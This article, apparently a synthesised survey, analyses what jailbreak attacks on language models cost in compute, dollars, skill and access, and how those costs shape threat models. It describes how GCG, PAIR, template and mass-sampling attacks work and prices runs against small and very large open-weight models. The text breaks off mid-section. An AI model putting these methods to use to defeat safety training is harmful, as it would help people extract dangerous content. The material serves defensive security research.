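# How attack compute cost shapes threat models for language model security

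## What an attack costs and what a threat model is

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and many also filter what users type and what the model writes back. Some attacks on these safeguards require a copy of the model and a large number of graphics processors, while others require only an ordinary account and some patience. These requirements largely determine who can carry out an attack, so a developer worried about teenagers has to prepare for different attacks than one worried about foreign intelligence services.

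### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and threat models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. For example, if a chatbot refuses to write a message posing as a bank and the user rewords the request until it complies, the wording that worked is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

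In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else plants text in material the model will read, and that text makes the model act against the user. For example, a man asks an AI assistant to summarise his email, one message contains instructions aimed at the assistant, and the assistant forwards a private file to a stranger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and add that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, while injections hurt particular users through leaked data, altered files or unauthorised emails.

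A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and what resources they can use. A thin cable is enough for a bicycle left outside a bakery for five minutes, where the expected thief is a passer-by with no tools. A bicycle left at a railway station overnight needs a heavier lock, because the expected thief has bolt cutters and plenty of time. Whether the cable is secure depends on which thief it has to stop. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks on AI systems by similar criteria: the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

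Studies of language models tend to be vague about how much effort an attack takes. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget, and measure that budget in tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what this can hide. Two models are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first try and the other on the tenth. With a budget of ten tries, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second model took ten times as much effort to attack.

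### Three ways of finding an attack

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can therefore inspect every step of its computation. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish an intermediate case, in which the attacker lacks the weights but receives the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs as well as its text.

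Gradient-based attacks need the model's weights. A language model is a long chain of arithmetic, so calculus can estimate how a small change to each part of the input would shift the output. These estimates form the gradient. The best-known attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), attaches a short string to a harmful request and adjusts it over hundreds of rounds. In each round, it uses gradients to shortlist changes, then runs the model to see which one helps most. Open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, give every attacker the access this requires. To attack a closed model, an outsider has to compute the string on a stand-in (a cheaper or open model) and hope that it also works on the target. The method is hard to apply to text because text comes in separate units and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr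 and colleagues still call gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable.

In a query-based attack, which doesn't require the model's weights, a program sends an input, scores the reply and uses the score to choose the next input. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Ehghaghi and colleagues measured, a second language model rewrites the request after reading the target's last answer and a verdict on whether it was harmful. Nasr and colleagues built one search that breeds and mutates candidate prompts, and another that trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that come closer to succeeding. Each response the attacker requests from the target model is a target call. These attacks need only black-box access to the target, but the attacker must also have somewhere to run the attacking model.

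In a manual attack, a person writes the input, reads the reply and tries again. This requires only the access that any customer has. Nasr and colleagues point out that people find the best attacks this way in most of computer security. Hackers use automated tools, but they come up with the new ideas themselves. Image classifiers were an exception, because simple algorithms that needed little compute fooled them far more reliably than people could. Researchers who moved on to language models expected the same to happen there. Nasr and colleagues included human attackers in their tests through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

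### The currencies of cost

Computation is the easiest resource to count. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic, and usually reported in trillions (TFLOPs). Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to hours of processor time because the count stays the same whatever chip or software the attacker uses. They count the operations needed to run the target model, compute gradients where the attack needs them, run any attacking model, and run the judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Converting FLOPs to electricity, processor-hours or dollars means multiplying by a factor that depends on the hardware or the rental contract.

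Calls to the target model are a separate cost. On a commercial service, the provider owns the hardware, and the attacker pays per call or by subscription, up to whatever limit the provider sets. The attacker may also spend money to rent processors and sometimes to hire people.

Elapsed time matters when the target can change. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance for laboratories that certify chip cards in the European Union, gives two examples. If a card holds only its owner's keys, and the issuer cancels them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card holds keys that the whole system shares, an attack may be useful even after a year. Similarly, the value of a jailbreak that takes a month to develop depends on whether the provider will have changed the model or its filters by then.

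Skill is harder to quantify. ENISA distinguishes experts, who can invent new attacks or adapt complex ones, from proficient attackers, who can adjust settings as a manual describes. There is a similar gap in skill between running published code against a language model and designing an adaptive attack, which is built or tuned against a specific defence.

An attacker also risks being noticed and banned. Password security has long distinguished between guessing passwords at a login page, which is easy to detect and slow down, and guessing with a stolen copy of the file used to check passwords. Someone with the file can guess in private, limited only by the cost of computation. Calls to a hosted model are like guesses at the login page, because the provider can log them and close the account. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can work in private, like someone with the stolen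 file. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, lists reduced ability to monitor misuse among the effects of letting people run models locally.

An attacker can trade these costs against each other only within limits. Buying more processors will not produce the gradients of a model whose weights the developer keeps private. Extra machines shorten a search when its steps are independent, but in an attack like PAIR each attempt on a given request depends on the reply to the previous one. Sending calls faster saves time but makes a ban more likely. A novice can hire an expert, but that means telling another person the plan. Even comparisons of computation alone are rough. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may miss practical constraints such as memory bandwidth, delay, and how far the work can run in parallel. FLOP counts also leave out human effort.

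Certifiers of security products convert different kinds of attack effort into points on a single scale. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for such products, evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. EURO-MILS, a project on high-security computer systems, lists the factors as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares the general scoring with the version for smartcards, and the two weight the factors differently. In the general method, more than six months of work earns 19 points and a team of multiple experts earns 8. In the smartcard version, for the stage of devising an attack, more than four months earns 6 and the team earns 7. A long effort is therefore worth more than twice as much as top expertise in the general method, but slightly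 less in the smartcard version. Committees chose these numbers to suit particular products, so a table for language models would have to start from scratch.

### Finding an attack and reusing one

Devising an attack often takes much more effort than repeating it, and smartcard evaluators score the two stages separately. ENISA calls them identification and exploitation. Identification covers creating the attack and demonstrating that it works, and it produces a script with step-by-step instructions. Exploitation covers a different person following the script on another card. That person does not have to work out where and when to interfere with the chip, so the second stage often takes less time and skill. In the extreme case, if identification reveals a master key common to all the cards, exploitation scores zero points.

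A published universal jailbreak comes close to that master key. One person may have spent weeks finding it, but everyone afterwards can just copy and paste it. A threat model that assumes every attacker needs the finder's effort will therefore exclude people who can in fact carry out the attack. ENISA notes that its assumption that the finder shares everything is a worst case, because rival criminal groups may well keep a profitable attack to themselves.

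Reuse also lowers costs for whoever made the original investment. In a study of how to protect model weights from theft, RAND (2024) warns against judging an attack's feasibility by its full cost. In RAND's example, an analyst might estimate that a way into the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state agency that already maintains such tools pays far less for one more use.

How long a published attack stays easy to carry out depends on whether anyone can repair the target. GlobalPlatform observes that smartcards are often difficult or impossible to update, whereas makers of connected devices often patch them regularly. Hosted language models are like connected devices, since the provider can retrain the model or add a filter. Downloaded weights are more like smartcards, because the developer can release a better version but nobody has to install it.

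The distinction between discovering an attack and reusing it also affects how to read measurements. One of the attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured, called JailBroken, picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random and applies it to the request. Their FLOP count for it covers running the target and the judge, but not the work of inventing the disguises. GCG's count does include the search for a string that works. Comparing the two in FLOPs therefore compares reuse with discovery. This is fair for estimating how much compute an attacker needs today, but misleading for estimating what it would take to break a model on which the old disguises have stopped working.

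### Four classes of attacker

RAND's study of weight theft also sorts attacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each definition describes roughly the most that an operation at that level can muster. Others have since adopted the scale, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions unchanged. Merging the two state levels leaves four classes, which are enough for attacks on a model's safeguards.

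| Class | RAND level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or inside access |
| Skilled individual | OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no inside access |
| Organised group | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no inside access |
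| State | OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| State, top priority | OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher at the company, who have far less money and expertise than criminal syndicates but have extensive access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment.

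The scale fits jailbreaks imperfectly. RAND designed it for theft and put the misuse of legitimate interfaces outside its scope. A jailbreaker already has an account, so $1,000 goes further than it would for a thief who starts with no access. The lowest level also assumes too much skill, since many people who might misuse a chatbot have no security expertise, and "novice" has to include them. Finally, RAND combines money, skill and access into a single scale on which attackers at each level can do everything those at lower levels can. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification. It seems reasonable for hacking operations, where large organisations employ the experts, but less so for jailbreaks, where a hobbyist who has spent a year talking to chatbots may be better than a well-funded criminal group that has never tried.

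### Work factor and Kerckhoffs's principle

Two ideas from older branches of security lead to different ways of testing a model. The first is to measure how much effort a break requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, borrowed the term "work factor" from analysts of physical security and advised designers to compare the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. It may be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, who would need about 26 days without a break to try them all at one guess every five seconds. It is inadequate against a computer that tries a million a second, which would finish in under half a second.

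Ehghaghi and colleagues want to apply this habit to language models. They argue that real attackers have finite budgets and look for a return, so developers could protect a model by making attacks more expensive as well as by making them fail more often. On this view, a developer can give up on perfect robustness and aim to make attacks cost more than realistic attackers will pay.

The other habit is to assume a strong opponent from the start. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design, so that only the key has to be secret. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for a stronger assumption, that the attacker knows how the defence works and also has a large amount of computing power. They want to learn whether a defence works,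 and leave aside how hard it is to break. They accept that some systems are safe purely because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't count a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours as one of them.

The two habits conflict less than they seem to. Kerckhoffs's second rule concerns what the enemy knows, not the enemy's resources. His first rule sets a requirement for work factor, since it asks that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise say to measure work factor against attackers who know the design. Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a dissenting view on secrecy, common among military specialists, that a design should be able to withstand disclosure but should stay secret anyway, because secrecy makes penetration harder and especially raises the risk of detection. A provider that keeps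 the details of its filters private gets some of that benefit, since an attacker who has to probe for the rules must make more calls that the provider can monitor.

The main disagreement is over whether a measured attack cost can be trusted. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts in 1975. They noted that the cost of guessing a password can be calculated because trying every combination is the only direct way in. Intruders defeat many other computer mechanisms indirectly, for example by finding a mistake in the implementation, and they said it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long that will take. Jailbreaks look much more like searching for such a mistake than like guessing a password. Any estimate of the cost of breaking a model is based on the attacks that somebody tried, so it is an upper bound that a better attack could suddenly lower. Ehghaghi and colleagues used no attacks adapted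 to particular defences, and say that including them would probably tighten their estimates.

Assuming a rich attacker avoids that problem but reveals little about how defences fare against weaker attackers. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most with success rates above 90%. A developer choosing among those twelve learns that none is safe against a determined expert with ample hardware, but very little about which would hold off a novice with $1,000. Nasr and colleagues leave for future work how much more cheaply someone could mount equally strong attacks.

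## Counting the computation in each kind of attack

Anyone can estimate an attack's computation on paper, from the size of the models involved and the amount of text they handle.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it uses each of its parameters, or weights, about once, in two operations: it multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens, called a forward pass, therefore takes about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOPs). For example, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs) to write a 250-token reply. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small for short texts.

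Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which goes through the same layers in reverse and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Each layer needs two sets of multiplications, one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer and one to find the gradient of the layer's own weights. An attacker who only wants to change the prompt could skip the second set, so "twice" is probably an overestimate for attacks.

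### What one step costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this rule to three attacks. They divide each attack into steps. In each step, the target generates a reply and a second model, the judge, classifies the reply as harmful or not. In the formulas below, Nₘ, Nⱼ and Nₐ are the parameter counts of the target, the judge and the attacking model.

The simplest attack is JailBroken, which wraps the request in a ready-made template. If the reply is R tokens long and the judge reads J tokens, a step costs

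2NₘR + 2NⱼJ

The first term is the target writing its reply and the second is the judge reading it. Choosing a template takes essentially no computation.

The judge in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, so against an 8-billion-parameter target, the compute for replying and for judging differs only in the number of tokens. Replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens. For the judge's input, a length of about 500 tokens fits the paper's results much better than the reported 1,800 to 2,200. JailBroken used an average of 9.2 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on one 8-billion-parameter model, but reading 2,000 tokens would take the judge 32 TFLOPs on its own. The experimenters also cut the request to 1,000 characters and the reply to 1,500 before the judge saw them. With a 500-token input, judging takes 8 TFLOPs and the reply takes 4, so judging is two-thirds of the compute in a step, compared with about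 nine-tenths at the reported length.

An attacker who tries ten templates on one request can read the ten replies without an automatic judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe the judge as there for evaluation, so most of its computation is best counted as part of running the experiment. An attacker with thousands of replies does need an automatic way to sort them, but still has to read replies. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had two people check 400 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 59% of those from ordinary single-reply attacks.

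PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure, adds one term:

2NₘR + 2NⱼJ + 2NₐA

Here A is the number of tokens that the attacking model reads and writes. The model reads its instructions, the goal, the previous attempt, the target's reply and the judge's verdict, then writes a new prompt. If these come to 700 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter attacker that Ehghaghi and colleagues used adds about 10 TFLOPs, for a total of about 22. The judge is harder to leave out here because its verdict goes into the next rewrite, although the attacking model could presumably judge the reply itself.

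GCG costs far more. If the request and the adversarial string together are S tokens long, a step costs

(128 + 3) × 2NₘS + 2NₘR + 2NⱼJ

The 128 is the number of candidate strings the attack tests in each step, with one forward pass for each. The 3 covers the gradient, with 2 for the backward pass and 1 for picking out promising changes from the whole vocabulary. With S at about 100 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter target, the first term is 210 TFLOPs, and the reply and the judge add 12 TFLOPs.

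So GCG uses only about 2% of its search compute on gradients. The rest goes to testing candidates, because the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing one token with another. The exact compute for a backward pass therefore has little effect on the total. When Ehghaghi and colleagues varied the assumed value of 3 between 2 and 4, the total for large models changed by about 1%.

How the judge is counted matters much more. Without a judge, a GCG step uses about 53 times as much compute as a template step. The ratio falls to about 18 with a 500-token judge and 7 with the 2,000-token judge. The judge adds the same amount of compute to every step, so including it makes the ratio smaller than it is for an attacker who reads the replies instead of using a judge.

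### Whole runs

Beyer and colleagues measured the computation per step of five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and listed how many steps each attack usually takes. Multiplying the two gives the computation for a full run on one harmful request. The last column is based on an assumed processor that sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, about 40% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

| Attack | What it does in a step | FLOPs per step | Usual steps | FLOPs per run | Time |
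|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A 13-billion-parameter model rewrites the request | 9.7×10¹³ | up to 90 | up to 8.7×10¹⁵ | up to 22 seconds |
| BEAST | Extends the prompt, keeping the most promising versions | 2.2×10¹⁴ | 40 | 8.8×10¹⁵ | 22 seconds |
| GCG | Tests 512 changes to a string | 3.3×10¹⁴ | 500 | 1.65×10¹⁷ | 7 minutes |
| AutoDAN | Breeds and paraphrases readable prompts | 1.6×10¹⁵ | 100 | 1.6×10¹⁷ | 7 minutes |
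| REINFORCE-GCG | As GCG, but also samples and judges replies | 1.4×10¹⁵ | 500 | 7×10¹⁷ | 29 minutes |

Sampling one 256-token reply takes 3.8×10¹² FLOPs, which matches the 2NL rule for the 7.5 billion parameters that Beyer and colleagues counted. A single GCG step takes as much computation as 87 such replies.

Compute estimates for the same attack can differ considerably between studies. Beyer and colleagues tested four times as many GCG candidates per step as Ehghaghi and colleagues, but their estimate of the compute per step is only about one and a half times as high, or roughly 43 tokens per candidate. The likely reason is caching. The start of the prompt is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can process it once and store the result, and Beyer and colleagues accounted for this saving. Their estimate for a PAIR step, by contrast, is over four times the 22 TFLOPs estimated above,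 equivalent to running the 13-billion-parameter attacker over 3,700 tokens. The compute PAIR needs depends heavily on which model does the rewriting and how much of the conversation it rereads.

The number of steps varies even more. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps. GCG's usual setting is 500, though Beyer and colleagues used 250.

### From FLOPs to dollars

A full GCG run of 500 steps takes 1.65×10¹⁷ ÷ 4×10¹⁴ ≈ 410 seconds, or just under seven minutes. The market rental price of an H100 was $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the run costs about 34 cents. At the $4.50 an hour that the cloud company Nebius lists in *AI Cloud pricing*, it costs 52 cents.

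The price depends on when and how the attacker rents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* reported a median advertised price of $3.53, compared with $2.74 for actual transactions. At these prices, the same GCG run costs between 19 and 52 cents.

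The assumed speed is a bigger source of error than the price. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests of up to ten steps each on one Nvidia L40S, a cheaper chip. If the 8-billion-parameter models were the ones that took ten hours, the chip was doing at most 12 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 3% of its rated speed. At that speed, a 500-step run would take nearly four hours. Nebius rents out the L40S from $1.55 an hour, so the run would cost about $6, more than ten times the idealized estimate. This is probably closer to what someone running research code would pay.

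An attacker could instead skip the search and sample 10,000 replies to one prompt. Generating them takes 3.8×10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than a quarter of the computation in the GCG run. At the assumed speed, this is 95 seconds of H100 time, or 8 cents. These figures don't measure how often the attack works.

The attacker also has to sort the 10,000 replies. An 8-billion-parameter judge reading 500 tokens for each reply would use 8×10¹⁶ FLOPs, twice as much as producing the replies, bringing the total to about 70% of the GCG run's compute. A person spending 30 seconds on each reply would need 83 hours. GCG's usual setup produces a single reply at the end, which the attacker can read in a few seconds.

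The second catch is that generating text uses a processor inefficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, and an H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a 256-token reply takes a little over a second when the chip works on nothing else. The arithmetic alone would take a hundredth of a second. Producing 10,000 replies one after another would therefore take about 3.4 hours and cost $10. To get near 95 seconds, the attacker has to generate many replies at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Beyer and colleagues also say that savings in FLOPs become savings in time only with batching and other optimisations.

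GCG's candidates are easier to process together because the model only has to read them. Ehghaghi and colleagues' running times seem to reflect this. By the formulas, a GCG step against an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 18 times as many operations as a template step, but their GCG runs took only six to ten times as many hours as their JailBroken runs.

### A very large open model

These sums change for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, called it the world's largest open-weight system when announcing it in July, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its parameters are divided into blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Hugging Face's model page, *Kimi K3*, each token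 uses 104 billion parameters in all, including 16 of the 896 experts.

In the FLOP count, N is the number of parameters in use, so each token takes about 14 times as many FLOPs as with Llama 3.1 8B. The scaled-up GCG run would take 2.3×10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about 1.6 hours on one processor at the assumed speed.

But no single processor can hold the model. The next token may use any of the experts, so all of them have to be in memory, including the 96% of the parameters that a given token doesn't use. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes even though Moonshot stores them in a compact 4-bit format. The model takes 14 times as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 8B and almost 100 times as much memory.

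vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the setup guide for a popular program for running models, asks for at least eight GB300s, which are among Nvidia's largest chips, or eight of AMD's equivalents. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, explains why a slightly smaller chip won't do: eight processors with 192 gigabytes each have about 1.5 terabytes between them, which barely covers the weights and leaves no room to work.

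Nebius charges $9.50 an hour for a B300, a closely related chip, and EconoTimes gives a market price of $10.85. Eight of them cost $76 to $87 an hour. If they all sustained the assumed speed, the GCG run would finish in 12 minutes and cost $15 to $17 in rental, but the attacker would also pay for the time spent loading the model and getting the code to work. The novice in the first section's table has $1,000, enough to rent the eight chips for about 12 hours. That allows quite a few runs if everything works, but it isn't much time for someone still learning how to run the attack.

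This estimate also understates the cost of computing gradients. vLLM is built for forward passes, and standard tools for backward passes are generally designed for 16-bit weights. Unpacked to 16 bits, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need at least twenty B300s. In practice that means three machines with eight each, at about $228 an hour. An attacker could avoid some of this expense by unpacking the weights one layer at a time, but would need a good engineer to do it.

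Sampling from K3 doesn't require any of this hardware, because Moonshot also sells access to the model online. *kimi k3*, a guide from another cloud company, Thunder Compute, lists the price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Ten thousand replies of 256 tokens would cost $38, plus a few dollars for reading the prompts. But K3 always reasons before it answers, so the outputs will probably be longer. At 2,000 tokens each, they would cost about $300.

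By the FLOP count, those longer replies need only about 2.9 processor-hours, or roughly $30 at B300 prices. The online price is ten times that. Some of the difference is presumably profit, and some covers idle machines and slow token-by-token generation. Converting FLOPs directly into dollars may therefore be off by a factor of ten, as with the L40S.

### What the count leaves out

FLOPs are a good measure for comparing attacks by someone who already has the weights, working code and enough memory. Counting them shows which parts of an attack use the most computation, and that the computation required is a weak barrier to attacking small models. Even at $6 a run, a novice with $1,000 could run GCG on more than 160 requests.

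The 34-cent figure doesn't apply to a closed model, because an outsider can't compute its gradients. A FLOP count gives the cost of an attack only if the attacker can run it.

Counting only computation also leaves out the cost of skilled labor. An engineer paid $100 an hour earns 34 cents in about 12 seconds, so an afternoon spent making GCG work on an unfamiliar model would cost more than a thousand runs. Published code removes much of this cost for popular models like Llama, but less of it for a model like K3.

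A figure for one run with good settings excludes the FLOPs used in tuning and failed runs. If the attacker tries ten settings before finding one that works, the computation goes up tenfold. Failures can add even more, because a failed run uses its whole budget. Beyer and colleagues tested GCG on a version of Llama 3 8B with an added defence, and about 3% of requests produced a harmful answer when they sampled one reply. Their 250-step runs would cost about 17 cents each on the H100, so each success would cost nearly $6.

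An attack that takes less computation can be easier to detect. Sampling 10,000 replies takes less than a quarter of the computation of a GCG run, but against a hosted model it means sending the provider 10,000 harmful requests. If an attacker runs GCG locally on a substitute model, the provider may see only one request.

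## Comparing attacks under equal budgets

Operation counts measure the compute an attack uses, whether or not it works. To find out which attack achieves the most with a given budget, researchers have to run several attacks on the same model and the same harmful requests, and decide what counts as an equal budget. Published success rates rarely allow such a comparison. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists attacker assumptions, query budgets and selection criteria among the things that differ between studies. Even its own controlled comparison allows 5 queries per run for one group of ready-made templates and 36 for another.

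A few groups have tried to compare attacks more fairly. They chose different measures of cost, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### A limit on strange text

GCG tends to produce strings that look like gibberish, so a provider could block many of them by rejecting any prompt that doesn't resemble ordinary writing. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) compares attacks that must get past such a filter and counts the computation each one uses.

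Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, on average, to a model that predicts each word from the words before it. An N-gram model makes these predictions by counting how often short runs of words occur in a large collection of text. For example, "glass of water" is common and has low perplexity, while "glass whereas seventeen" is rare and has high perplexity. The developer can look up which words made a prompt suspicious, which is harder with a neural network.

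Boreiko and colleagues ran the attacks on 300 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Attacks based on discrete optimisation, meaning an automated search over individual tokens, did better than attacks written by a language model. PRS, which clearly did best, starts from a handwritten template, then tries random changes to a string and keeps those that help. Unlike GCG, it computes no gradients, so these results don't show that gradients give an attack an advantage.

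PRS also benefits from work that isn't counted in FLOPs. Boreiko and colleagues included every model that takes part in an attack, such as the judge, but they could count only the computation done while the attack runs. They point out that an attacker who looked up a finished jailbreak in a table would use zero FLOPs, and they name PRS and AutoDAN as attacks whose FLOP counts leave out the work of making their ready-made prompts. Each attack also kept its own stopping rule, so the attacks used different amounts of computation under the same perplexity limit.

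### Ten steps for each attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues instead gave each attack ten steps per request and recorded how much computation it had used by the time it had succeeded on half the requests. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table gives the average TFLOPs per request at that 50% mark, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

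| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates (JailBroken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
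| Tulu 3 8B, after RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GCG used about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 17 times as much as the templates. By the formulas in the paper, a full GCG step against this model takes about 195 TFLOPs, so GCG reached the 50% mark after roughly two steps. The templates also took about two steps, at about 12 TFLOPs each, so almost all of the 17-fold gap comes from the computation each step requires. The experiment ran GCG for only ten steps, while a usual run lasts 500, so it gives little evidence of what GCG could achieve with a full run.

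Some of the averages are smaller than the compute needed for a single full step. On the base version of Tulu 3, GCG used an average of 59 TFLOPs, though a full step takes about 220. Early stopping explains part of this. The procedure first sends each request to the model without any search and stops if the reply is judged harmful, so only the remaining requests need a search. If about a quarter of the requests needed one round of search, the average would be near 60. However, three-quarters of the requests would then have succeeded on the first try, and the 50% mark would have come at about 12 TFLOPs, so the exact figure remains unexplained.

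The judge is another reason for caution, especially about PAIR. It receives the latest version of the prompt and the reply, but not the original request. In one of the paper's worked examples, PAIR rewrites a request about pirated downloads until it is about how to share open-source software, and the judge marks the answer as harmful. That answer would be useless to an attacker who wanted the original information. Ehghaghi and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

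### Model size, training and type of harm

GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that making a model larger gives strong protection against compute-heavy attacks but very little against low-compute ones.

Most of this contrast comes from the number of FLOPs each step takes. A GCG step takes about 21 TFLOPs on the small model and 195 on the large one. A template step takes about 8 and 12, because the same 8-billion-parameter judge accounts for most of the computation in both cases. Dividing the reported totals by these per-step figures gives about one step on the small model and two on the large one, for both attacks. An attacker running GCG on their own hardware still has to do the extra computation, but the 20-fold rise mostly reflects the model's size rather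 than its resistance to attack.

The success rates after ten steps are better evidence of resistance. GCG's rate fell from 99% to 73% on the larger model, while the templates' rate fell only from 99% to 94%. So the larger model probably resists GCG somewhat better, at least early in the search. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models are not consistently more robust unless developers train them explicitly for safety, and that attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more computation.

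The Tulu 3 results are easier to interpret because all four versions have 8 billion parameters. The base version has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally on tasks where a program can check the answer (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). The model was hardest to attack after SFT, when templates succeeded on 50% of requests. The success rate rose to 67% after DPO and 90% after RLVR.

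Developers normally release the last version, which here was much easier to attack than an earlier one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the DPO data contained few adversarial examples and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards did little to reinforce careful refusals. The difference between the last two versions is clear only for templates. After RLVR, GCG needed slightly less computation on HarmBench but slightly more on JailbreakBench, a second collection of 100 requests that partly overlaps with the first.

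Extra safety training also had mixed effects. Qwen3 4B SafeRL is Qwen3 4B trained further with reinforcement learning to resist harmful requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and the templates' success rate barely changed, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the training used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why GCG succeeded more often after it.

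The compute an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the SafeRL model with templates, they needed about five times as much compute to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests. On JailbreakBench, the gap between the hardest and easiest categories was about threefold. The likely cause is that safety training datasets cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others. The average over all requests would therefore mislead a developer worried about criminal hackers, because much of the extra protection went to other categories.

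### Fitting curves to the results

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured attacks in FLOPs, but they looked at how success grows with computation instead of picking one threshold. They compared optimisation, rewriting by a language model, repeated sampling and genetic search, which breeds and mutates prompts. To each attack's results they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. In its simplest form,

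S(C) = S_max (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the computation used, S_max is the success the attack would reach with an unlimited budget, and C₀ sets how quickly it gets there.

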